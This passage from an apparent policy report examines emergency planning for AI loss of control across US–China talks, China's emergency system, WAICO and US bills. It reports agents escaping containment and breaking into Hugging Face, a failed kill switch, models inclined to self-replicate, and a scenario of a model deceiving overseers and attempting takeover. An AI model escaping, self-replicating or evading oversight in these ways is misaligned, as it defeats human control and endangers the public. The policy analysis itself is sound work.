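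The record of hotlines between the United States and China is discouraging. *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, describes a presidential telephone link agreed in 1997 and a military one in use since 2008. The military line allows 48 hours for a response, which would be far too long for dealing with an escaped AI agent, and American officials have complained that calls sometimes go unanswered. In 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call after American forces shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon.

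### The unofficial dialogues and the Venice statement

Scientists and former officials have also met in unofficial dialogues, where they can explore ideas without committing their governments. CISS takes part in these dialogues, and according to a podcast it produced on the subject, keeping channels open may itself reduce risk (CISS).

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading researchers from China and the West, have dealt most directly with emergencies. In September 2024 participants met in Venice and warned in a statement that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. The signatories included Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted governments to create an international body through which national AI safety authorities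 would agree on emergency preparedness. Developers would register their most advanced models, disclose information about them and report incidents. The authorities would set "tripwires" (called triggers in this report) and draw up contingency plans. The signatories also wanted developers to demonstrate that powerful models were safe, and governments to fund research into verifying one another's compliance.

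This outline, written almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in, was unusually complete for its time. It named most of the parts of a response plan but did not specify what the tripwires should be or what a government should do when a model crossed one. Those are the hardest decisions, and scientists cannot make them for governments.

Further statements followed in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in 2026. The Shanghai signatories, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, said that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' control. They asked for proof of safety before deployment and for red lines that countries could verify. These measures are mainly preventive, but if governments agreed on red lines, a breach would be an obvious event to report through an incident channel.

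Parts of the Venice proposal have since appeared in official texts, though this does not prove that officials got the ideas from the scientists. The channel announced in September 2026 could carry incident reports, and the Finnish–Norwegian call for states to meet when models cross capability thresholds resembles a tripwire. The published US–China texts do not include model registration, tripwires or contingency plans.

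### Whether the talks matter

Supporters of the talks argue that only the two governments could stop an escaped model. If an American model escaped to a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government could have it switched off, but the UN and the signatories of the Paris Call could not. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, called information-sharing "an obvious win for both sides". Xiao, deputy director of CISS, believes the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while they compete.

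Sceptics can quote Trump, who told Fox News in May that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", though he also said he wanted some. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

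The sceptics are right that the talks have produced little of substance so far. After two and a half years, the official record consists of a principle about nuclear weapons, an understanding about military AI that Bessent described in an interview, and a promise to set up a channel. Wider disputes can also interrupt even narrow, practical dialogue. The military forum that Godek and Elmgren take as their model has broken down before, and the American readout from Lima welcomed the resumption of its meetings.

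An incident channel can still be useful between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Rivals need such a channel more than allies do because they are quicker to suspect an attack. The channel also doesn't require either country to slow its AI development or accept the other's rules, so it should survive disputes over chips better than an agreement on guardrails would.

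Other channels matter besides the one between the two governments. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the July intrusion by comparing their findings directly, and an agent could just as easily escape to a country that is party to neither arrangement. Godek and Elmgren sensibly want company representatives in the working groups. A Chinese cloud company that could reach an American developer's security team might resolve a small incident before the two governments had made contact.

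The talks are at the second level of planning. Both governments have mentioned human control of AI and agreed in writing that they need a way to communicate about incidents. They would reach the third level by naming the offices responsible and writing down which events each must report and how quickly. To reach the fourth, they would have to make the procedure cover an escaped model specifically and have the duty officers in both capitals practise it together, preferably with a cloud company taking part.

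## China's emergency planning and the World AI Cooperation Organization

If an American official used the new incident channel to report that a model had escaped in Shanghai, Chinese officials would handle the report within an emergency system that already covers floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. China has written more procedures for AI incidents than the UN or the AI summits, but most of them deal with illegal content, leaked data and attacks on AI services. None clearly covers an AI system that escapes control on its own.

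At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI that month, warned in July 2025 that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety.

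### How the emergency system works

The main statute is the Emergency Response Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), which took effect in its current form on 1 November 2024. It defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and calls for emergency measures. The words "may cause" are important for AI because they let officials act before any damage occurs. The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public order, and it divides the work into four phases:

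1. Prevention and preparedness: governments write plans, and organisations look for hazards and remove them.
2. Monitoring and early warning: officials collect signs of trouble and issue blue, yellow, orange or red warnings, with red the most serious.
3. Response and rescue: a government takes command, controls the source of the danger and helps the people affected.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: officials repair the damage, establish the cause and report the lessons to the next level of government.

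Officials rank accidents, natural disasters and health incidents by severity, based on factors such as the harm to society and the area affected. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 uses this ranking to decide who normally takes command:

| Severity | Who normally commands |
|---|---|
| Especially major | The provincial Party committee and government, with central leaders making the main decisions |
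| Major | The provincial Party committee and government |
| Relatively large | The city's Party committee and government |
| General | The county's Party committee and government |

The county government acts first in every case. It must try to contain the incident and immediately report it to the level above, or directly to a higher level if necessary. When an incident crosses an administrative boundary, the governments involved respond together or the authority above them takes over. For the worst incidents, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) can create a national command that includes military officials.

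The government in command can close premises, ban the use of equipment and stop business activities that might make the harm worse. It can also requisition property and demand information from companies. These powers would be very useful against an escaped model. They would give the Chinese government a clear legal basis for ordering a data centre within its borders to close.

### Where AI appears in the national plan

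The plan, which Xinhua published as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, replaced one from 2005. It mentions AI once, in a passage that requires local governments and the relevant departments to strengthen "comprehensive monitoring" of a long list of subjects, including the weather, earthquakes, plant pests and the movement of people. In translation, the list ends with "unusual financial movements, network data security, artificial intelligence safety and so on" (金融异动、网络数据安全、人工智能安全等). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase could refer to harm from a model's own behaviour, an attack on the model, or both.

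Under this passage, officials must improve their monitoring networks, share information, look for early signs of an emergency, and propose warnings and countermeasures. The plan doesn't specify which signs of trouble they should look for in AI. It also gives AI companies no special duty to supply the information, though a county government could hardly monitor a model inside a developer's data centre without the developer's help.

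AI is missing from two other lists where including it would have had more effect. One lists the types of incident the plan covers, such as nuclear accidents, epidemics and cybersecurity incidents, and the other assigns departments to lead the response. An escaped model would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, which would put the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in charge. The CAC would be a reasonable choice because it also regulates AI, but it would need more than an ordinary cyberattack plan, which is designed for attacks by human hackers.

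AI companies must still meet the National People's Congress Standing Committee's requirement that every organisation regularly assess hazards and report possible emergencies to the local government. However, the law requires a specific emergency plan only from certain businesses, including mines, smelters, chemical handlers and public transport operators. The maximum fine for organisations that fail in their duties is 1 million yuan (roughly $145,000), which would mean little to a frontier developer. Authorities can also suspend a company's business or revoke its licence, which would matter much more.

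Suppose a developer in Hangzhou finds that an agent has copied a model to rented machines in Shanghai and Guizhou. Under the general rules, the developer would try to contain the incident and report it to the county government. Because three provincial-level governments are involved, the case could quickly move up to the State Council. The CAC would probably coordinate the response, and officials in each place could order the machines switched off. The system could work well once someone had recognised the danger, but it is weak at the start, when the company may not know that its agent is responsible and the county official who receives the report may not understand it.

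Two general rules in the plan would help officials decide when to escalate. They must immediately report any incident that might become major, whatever its current severity. For extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous, they should decisively raise the level of response. These rules suit a missing copy of a model better than Gruetzemacher's rule, which depends on the damage already done, but they also make false alarms more likely, especially if officials fear punishment for reacting too slowly.

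### What Framework 2.0 contains on loss of control

Loss of control appears more clearly in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. TC260, a national committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, developed the framework with China's computer emergency response centre under the CAC's guidance. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework is not binding, but in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would turn similar guidance into rules.

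The framework's new list of principles for trustworthy AI begins with human control. It says developers should build a "human control system" into critical stages so that people make the final decision. For "extreme situations", it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", though such a switch can fail, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the 2024 version had already raised the possibility of AI developing self-awareness beyond human control. Geopolitechs compares the 2024 version to a declaration and the 2025 version to an instruction manual, with practical measures such as rolling a model back to an earlier version.

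It is unclear how much priority Chinese officials give to loss of control. The framework lists it among nearly 30 risks, and Sheehan and Singer point out that control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control of human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Some views may have changed since then. In September 2026, TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework and China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control, according to briefings listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

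Chinese institutions may also mean different things by the term. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control of AI in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes a system failing to operate as people intend from people losing the ability to steer it. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer has failed in the first sense, but its operator can still switch it off. Without an agreed definition, a rule requiring companies to report "loss of control" could produce thousands of trivial reports or almost none.

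### The incident guidelines

A week after Framework 2.0, TC260 published its most practical document for emergencies, a set of guidelines on how companies that provide generative AI services should prepare for and respond to security incidents. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counted ten categories of incident. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* groups them into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks.

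The guidelines apply the four phases to a company:

- Before an incident, the company sets up a response team, decides how staff will escalate problems, and holds training and drills.
- During normal operation, it monitors the model's inputs and outputs in real time, with automatic alerts.
- When something goes wrong, it classifies the incident, activates its plan and contains the problem, perhaps by suspending the service or retraining the model. It notifies regulators of significant incidents.
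- Afterwards, it reviews what happened and updates its procedures.

Concordia AI found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines, though a company that followed this procedure would be better prepared for many kinds of emergency. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) presents the guidelines as a content control standard. Much of their emphasis is on content, but they also cover data theft and cyberattacks. Concordia AI's example of a top-level incident is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

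The severity scale would be a poor guide to how serious an escape is, because it is based on the importance of the service and data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI's agents had returned to the internet but had caused little known damage, so a company using this scale would probably have put the incident in one of the lowest tiers. The agents were also in an internal test, and guidelines for companies that provide AI services may not cover internal tests.

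Other Chinese policy documents have similar limits. The Cybersecurity Law, revised in October 2025, provides for better monitoring of AI risks but gives developers no new duties. A 90-page TC260 report on AI agents covers mostly near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and give people ways to intervene show some concern about loss of control.

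The incident guidelines call for drills, and the national plan requires the departments that lead on each emergency plan to hold them regularly. There appears to be no public record of a Chinese drill for any AI incident, though companies may have held some privately. A drill based on the guidelines would probably rehearse a data leak or a wave of false content, which would not test whether anyone could find an escaped model.

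The closest thing to a real test came in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues regard the episode as limited but real evidence of AI acting against its users' intentions. It also showed that Chinese regulators can act quickly on a warning sign, although telling offices to stop using a program is much easier than tracking down an agent that nobody has chosen to run.

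### The proposal to add frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, proposed a way to extend this system to catastrophic risks. They first published the proposal in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* and revised it for a conference in June 2026. They point out that China requires companies to assess models before release and report incidents, but does much less to make them reduce catastrophic risk throughout research and development. The existing tests cover 31 risks, mostly related to content, discrimination, individual rights and service reliability.

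To fix this, they would require each frontier developer to have a frontier safety policy, with thresholds and planned safeguards like those that companies promised at the Seoul summit. The thresholds would have to cover dangerous capabilities that the developer's current model lacks. Chinese developers already have to register a model before offering many AI services to the public, and regulators would make both the policy and catastrophic-risk tests conditions of registration.

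Chinese laboratories already test for some dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI reports that in one Shanghai AI Laboratory test, more than half of 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication" in situations such as an overload of the system they ran on.

Using the registration system is sensible because regulators would not have to build a new one, and they could refuse to register a model from a company that broke its promises. Voluntary policies have a weak record. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, but by December 2025 none had published the safety framework it promised. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to make such policies binding.

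The proposal would do less for emergencies than its title suggests, because it mostly consists of what this report calls prevention. Zhang and colleagues count measures that make a catastrophe less likely as emergency preparedness, and they say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. They acknowledge that their policies mainly serve the first two phases of China's system and may not work well against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Registration also comes late in a model's development, so it would not by itself prevent an escape during training.

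Their briefer suggestions for the later phases would do more to fill the gap in emergency response. They want developers to have dedicated channels for alerting the authorities, cloud companies to watch for AI systems copying themselves, and both to cut off dangerous models quickly. They also recommend regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. Regulators could add these measures to the existing incident guidelines without first settling which capabilities are dangerous.

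### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has pursued international cooperation through the UN and through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States is not a member.

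The signing took place on the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity. That aim is broad enough that it could include responding to emergencies, but the organisation could equally end up mostly training engineers and sharing computing power.

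The chair's statement from that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai was more specific, calling for emergency response and international crisis-management mechanisms. China's main AI conference has therefore taken up the subject, but the statement does not oblige governments to create these mechanisms. According to Concordia AI, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference had already proposed a UN-centred framework for early warning and emergency response. If China wants such mechanisms, it will have to decide whether to pursue them through the UN, WAICO or both.

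Supporters see WAICO mainly as a way to give poorer countries a share in AI and in the rules for it. Xi called its creation an answer to the Global South. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. He described the organisation as a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals, and Chinese diplomats present it as a complement to the UN. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai want China to go beyond selling technology to developing countries and provide long-term help with computing infrastructure, training and safety evaluation tools, so that these countries do not become dependent in a new way.

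More sceptical observers see a contest for influence. Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that the organisation would represent "China and its allies" internationally, while the CAC kept to its own rules at home. Russia, Belarus and Cuba joined, which fits that prediction, but so did Brazil and Indonesia, which are not Chinese allies in the usual sense. Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, describes the AI race as a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries use and who sets the global rules. WAICO could help China with both. Before the organisation existed, the United States had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies.

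Both readings can be correct, since a country can gain influence by offering others something they want. For an emergency, it matters more whether WAICO can connect people who are able to act. Its members could keep the kind of emergency contact list that the UN lacks, and Chinese experts could help governments that have no incident response team. Their help would be especially useful if many members run Chinese open-weight models. But without the United States, the organisation could not reach most of the leading American developers. It would need a link to the US–China incident channel or to the signatories of the Paris Call.

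### Whether China was first

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, two Australian campaigners for a national AI crisis plan, make the strongest claim for China's system. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, they write that China was the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level and is the only one with a national plan for an AI crisis. They say the February 2025 plan lists AI security as "a potential national disaster", alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues take the plan's reference to AI as evidence that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks.

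The plan's text does not support such strong readings. It puts AI on a list of subjects to monitor that also includes plant pests, so being listed does not mean that officials expect a catastrophe. The plan does not include AI among its types of emergency or make any department responsible for it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) described the change more accurately, saying that high-level plans for public safety and emergencies "referenced" AI safety.

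China may well have been the first country to put AI in its general national emergency plan, and its incident guidelines of September 2025 were an early attempt at a detailed procedure. Both are achievements, but together they do not amount to a national plan for an AI crisis, because the general plan has no procedure for AI and the guidelines are for individual companies. Grundy and Sadler are right that an ordinary cyber plan may bring the wrong people together when a model escapes, and China has not yet solved that problem either.

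### China's level of planning

China is at the third of the four levels of planning, higher than the UN, the summits and the US–China talks. Its incident guidelines are a written procedure for AI, and its Emergency Response Law gives officials strong powers and requires companies to report possible emergencies. China is not at the fourth level, because no published procedure deals specifically with loss of control and there is no public record of a rehearsal.

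The Chinese system's standard way to close this gap is a special plan, which sits below the general plan and specifies who leads the response to a particular kind of emergency and what conditions start it. A special plan for AI could put the CAC in charge and use observable triggers, such as a model running on computers that its developer did not authorise. It would also make rehearsal much more likely, because the department that drafted it would have to hold regular drills, and officials who failed to hold them could be punished.

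## The United States government and Congress

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies, so the US government could stop more of the world's frontier models than any other government. It has published less than China about how it would do so. In June 2026 an improvised order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline the same day. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would set up a proper procedure, but none has become law.

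### The 2024 study of federal readiness

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether federal officials could detect an AI emergency, warn the right people and respond in time. One of their three scenarios is about loss of control. In it, a developer's new model speeds up the company's AI research about tenfold. Tests suggest the model may soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it and break out of the company's secure systems. The safety team wants to slow down, but executives refuse because a less careful rival might get ahead. Within days or months, the system becomes more intelligent than the best human scientists, and it persuades staff to give it more computing power until it can attempt a takeover.

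In another scenario, a foreign state steals the weights of a similar model with an insider's help. In the last, a company publishes the weights of a model whose safeguards look sound. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and the model helps people develop biological weapons. Nobody can recall weights once they are out, so Wasil and colleagues concentrate on prevention in both cases.

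In the scenario of a runaway research system, the proposed response is for the government to halt development, secure the weights and bring together AI and national security experts within 48 hours. These steps are sensible, but the proposal cites no law under which an official could order the halt. Such a law matters here because the executives have already refused to slow down.

The study also found gaps at earlier stages, when dangers are reported and warnings passed on. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers had to report the results of safety tests, but not dangerous capabilities that staff noticed outside those tests. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not understand why it mattered. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when the people leading its July response did not understand what colleagues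 had seen in May. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Even if it had still applied, the order might not have required OpenAI to report what staff saw in May.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations. The government has acted on few of them:

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff | No public programme |
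| A hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies | No public sign of one |
| Auditors or inspectors inside AI companies | Companies have promised to hire outside auditors; a draft bill would put government evaluators inside them |
| An AI emergency preparedness office | Not created |
| More expertise and awareness of threats | Partly done, through model testing and congressional hearings |
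| Response plans with triggers for particular scenarios | None published |
| Regular emergency drills | No federal requirement |
| Protection of model weights | Left mostly to the companies |
| A clear division of work between agencies | Unsettled; the main bills choose three different departments |
| International coordination | An incident channel with China, agreed but without published rules |

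Most of the progress has been in learning about AI. Officials still lack the hotline, plans and drills they would need in the first hours of an emergency, though these would be among the cheapest items on the list.

### What the executive branch has done

The Trump administration's main AI policy document, *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, has a short passage on incident response. It calls for incident response teams to include AI in their standards and response frameworks. It also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal cyber agency, to revise its incident playbooks to account for AI systems, and it encourages agencies and companies to share information about vulnerabilities. The passage is concerned with AI failures that could disrupt essential services. The plan separately supports research on controlling AI, but it has no instructions for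 dealing with a system that escapes.

It also gives a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests frontier models for risks to national security. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models before release. CAISI's staff would be valuable in an emergency because they would already know the models. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot order a developer to stop anything.

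In the annual defence policy law for 2026, Congress required a Pentagon steering committee to study AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and to report by the end of January 2027. The committee must examine the department's own use of such systems and the risks they pose to the department. Its report could include emergency planning, but the law does not make the Pentagon responsible for responding if an AI escapes from a civilian company.

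Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that participation would be voluntary. According to ML Strategies, the order also set 30-day deadlines for strengthening the government's cyber defences and directed prosecutors' resources towards criminal misuse of AI. Better defences would help against both human hackers and an escaped AI agent, but the rest of the order deals with prevention and crime.

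On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, officials discussed the vetting framework with the leading companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but cloud companies and state officials can't follow an emergency procedure they have never seen.

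### The September agreement with company heads

Trump signed an accord with technology executives at the White House on 29 September, nine days after an OpenAI agent escaped containment for the second time that summer. The signatories included Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord has four voluntary steps. Companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditors' findings. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the agreed standards include protections against unintended access to systems, the part of the accord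 most relevant to the events of July.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". That summary is a little harsh, because a competent auditor who tested OpenAI's kill switch in August might have found that it did not work. The larger problem for emergency planning is that the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and none of the reported steps would require the company to tell the government about an escape.

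Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it. The text allows for Congress to turn the steps into law later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the accord, said that "how we address those risks is still under discussion". The voluntary approach has since become somewhat firmer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

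No published federal response plan appears to name loss of control. The term does appear in several of the bills before Congress, with definitions.

### The bills in December 2026

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that passed committee over the summer had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September. The five bills below are the most relevant to an emergency. The AI Risk Evaluation Act and the MONITOR Act mainly control which models reach the market, while the other three also let an official intervene in an emergency.

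| Bill | Who could order what | Trigger | How soon after enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department would test models; a developer that refused could not deploy | A model trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Testing programme within 90 days |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce Department could refuse to approve a model | The planned release of an advanced model | No start date reported |
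| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model, including inside the company | A serious emergency; reporting duties start much earlier | Main rules within 180 days in the July version |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The commerce secretary could halt a model or block its release | "Serious and immediate danger" | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
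| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary could order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model | A "covered incident", including loss of control | Orders apparently at once; rules on shutdown capability within 90 days |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Its main feature, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, is a testing programme that developers of the largest models would have to join before releasing them. The programme would also propose ways to contain dangerous systems and plan for contingencies, so the bill could eventually produce the kind of plan that Wasil and colleagues wanted. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, points out in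 *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the bill does not make companies disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and training, so even under the bill the government might have known nothing about those models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be similarly limited in an emergency. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Licensing gives the government strong leverage over a company that wants to sell a model, but much less over a model that has already escaped the company's control.

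Two other Senate proposals were less settled. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a negotiators' draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill, but in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on it or its rivals.

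#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
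- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four triggers for reporting do not require any harm. This is a strength, since an escape may do little damage at first. But the commentary also objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. If so, officials might learn of an escape in its first days and have to wait for it to become worse before they could act.

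The July version would have created an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive the reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that this version would also have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that a company was using only internally, which would fill the gap in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The article also found that the FRONTIER Act specified little about the new office, which matters because the quality of an emergency order depends on the staff who advise on it.

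Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and it adds broader incident reporting and civil penalties related to near misses. The penalties need careful drafting so that they encourage companies to report near misses. If a company could be fined for having a near miss, and not only for hiding one, it would have a reason not to look for them.

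#### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills they compared. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight. This would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, the source of the danger in Wasil and colleagues' loss of control scenario.

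The draft would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months later. If that delay applies to the evaluators, the secretary would have the power to halt a model 18 months before having the people best placed to advise when to use it.

The trigger for this power is also vague. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described it as a power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI's response to the outline, calls this standard a matter of judgment rather than measurement. It recommends concrete signals, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and a named decision-maker with a deputy. Some room for judgment is necessary because no list will cover every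 emergency, but a list would make it easier for an official to defend a shutdown. The sponsors are still asking for comments and could add one.

### How the off switch would work

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. They cited the Hugging Face break-in, but Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the intrusion. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is the most detailed federal proposal for responding to loss of control:

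1. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, has 90 days to issue rules. Companies must be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. If the secretary determines, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order action proportionate to it.
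3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and activity records, tells users where practicable and confirms that it has complied. The department then checks, for example by inspecting the site.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to court. The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders it.

A company that ignored a shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power.

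A covered incident can be an unintended action that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. It can also be interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission. This definition is much broader than the international one and might cover an agent that wiped a customer's database. The requirement that orders be proportionate should prevent the worst overreactions, but companies might have to report many minor incidents.

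The power is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes it as a power over models that pose "a catastrophic risk", but the text allows an order only once an incident "has occurred". Evidence that a model was about to escape might therefore not be enough. The SAFE AI draft allows action before an incident but does not specify what evidence is needed. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary act on strong evidence that one of the listed incidents is imminent.

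### What the switch could and could not stop

An off switch works best when the model runs on computers that its developer owns, or rents and manages, because the developer controls those machines and can stop every copy it knows about. Most of OpenAI's trouble in July involved models on such computers. The bill might have helped with the clean-up, since a government inspection might have been quicker to find the version of the model that OpenAI at first missed.

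It is less clear that the bill would have applied. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but a company lawyer could dispute this just as plausibly. The exclusion is reasonable because testers need to provoke bad behaviour without filing a report each time, but it should end as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test.

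It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. It applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others, for example through a hosted service. A model that a company uses only to speed up its own research might not be covered, even if the company sells other models.

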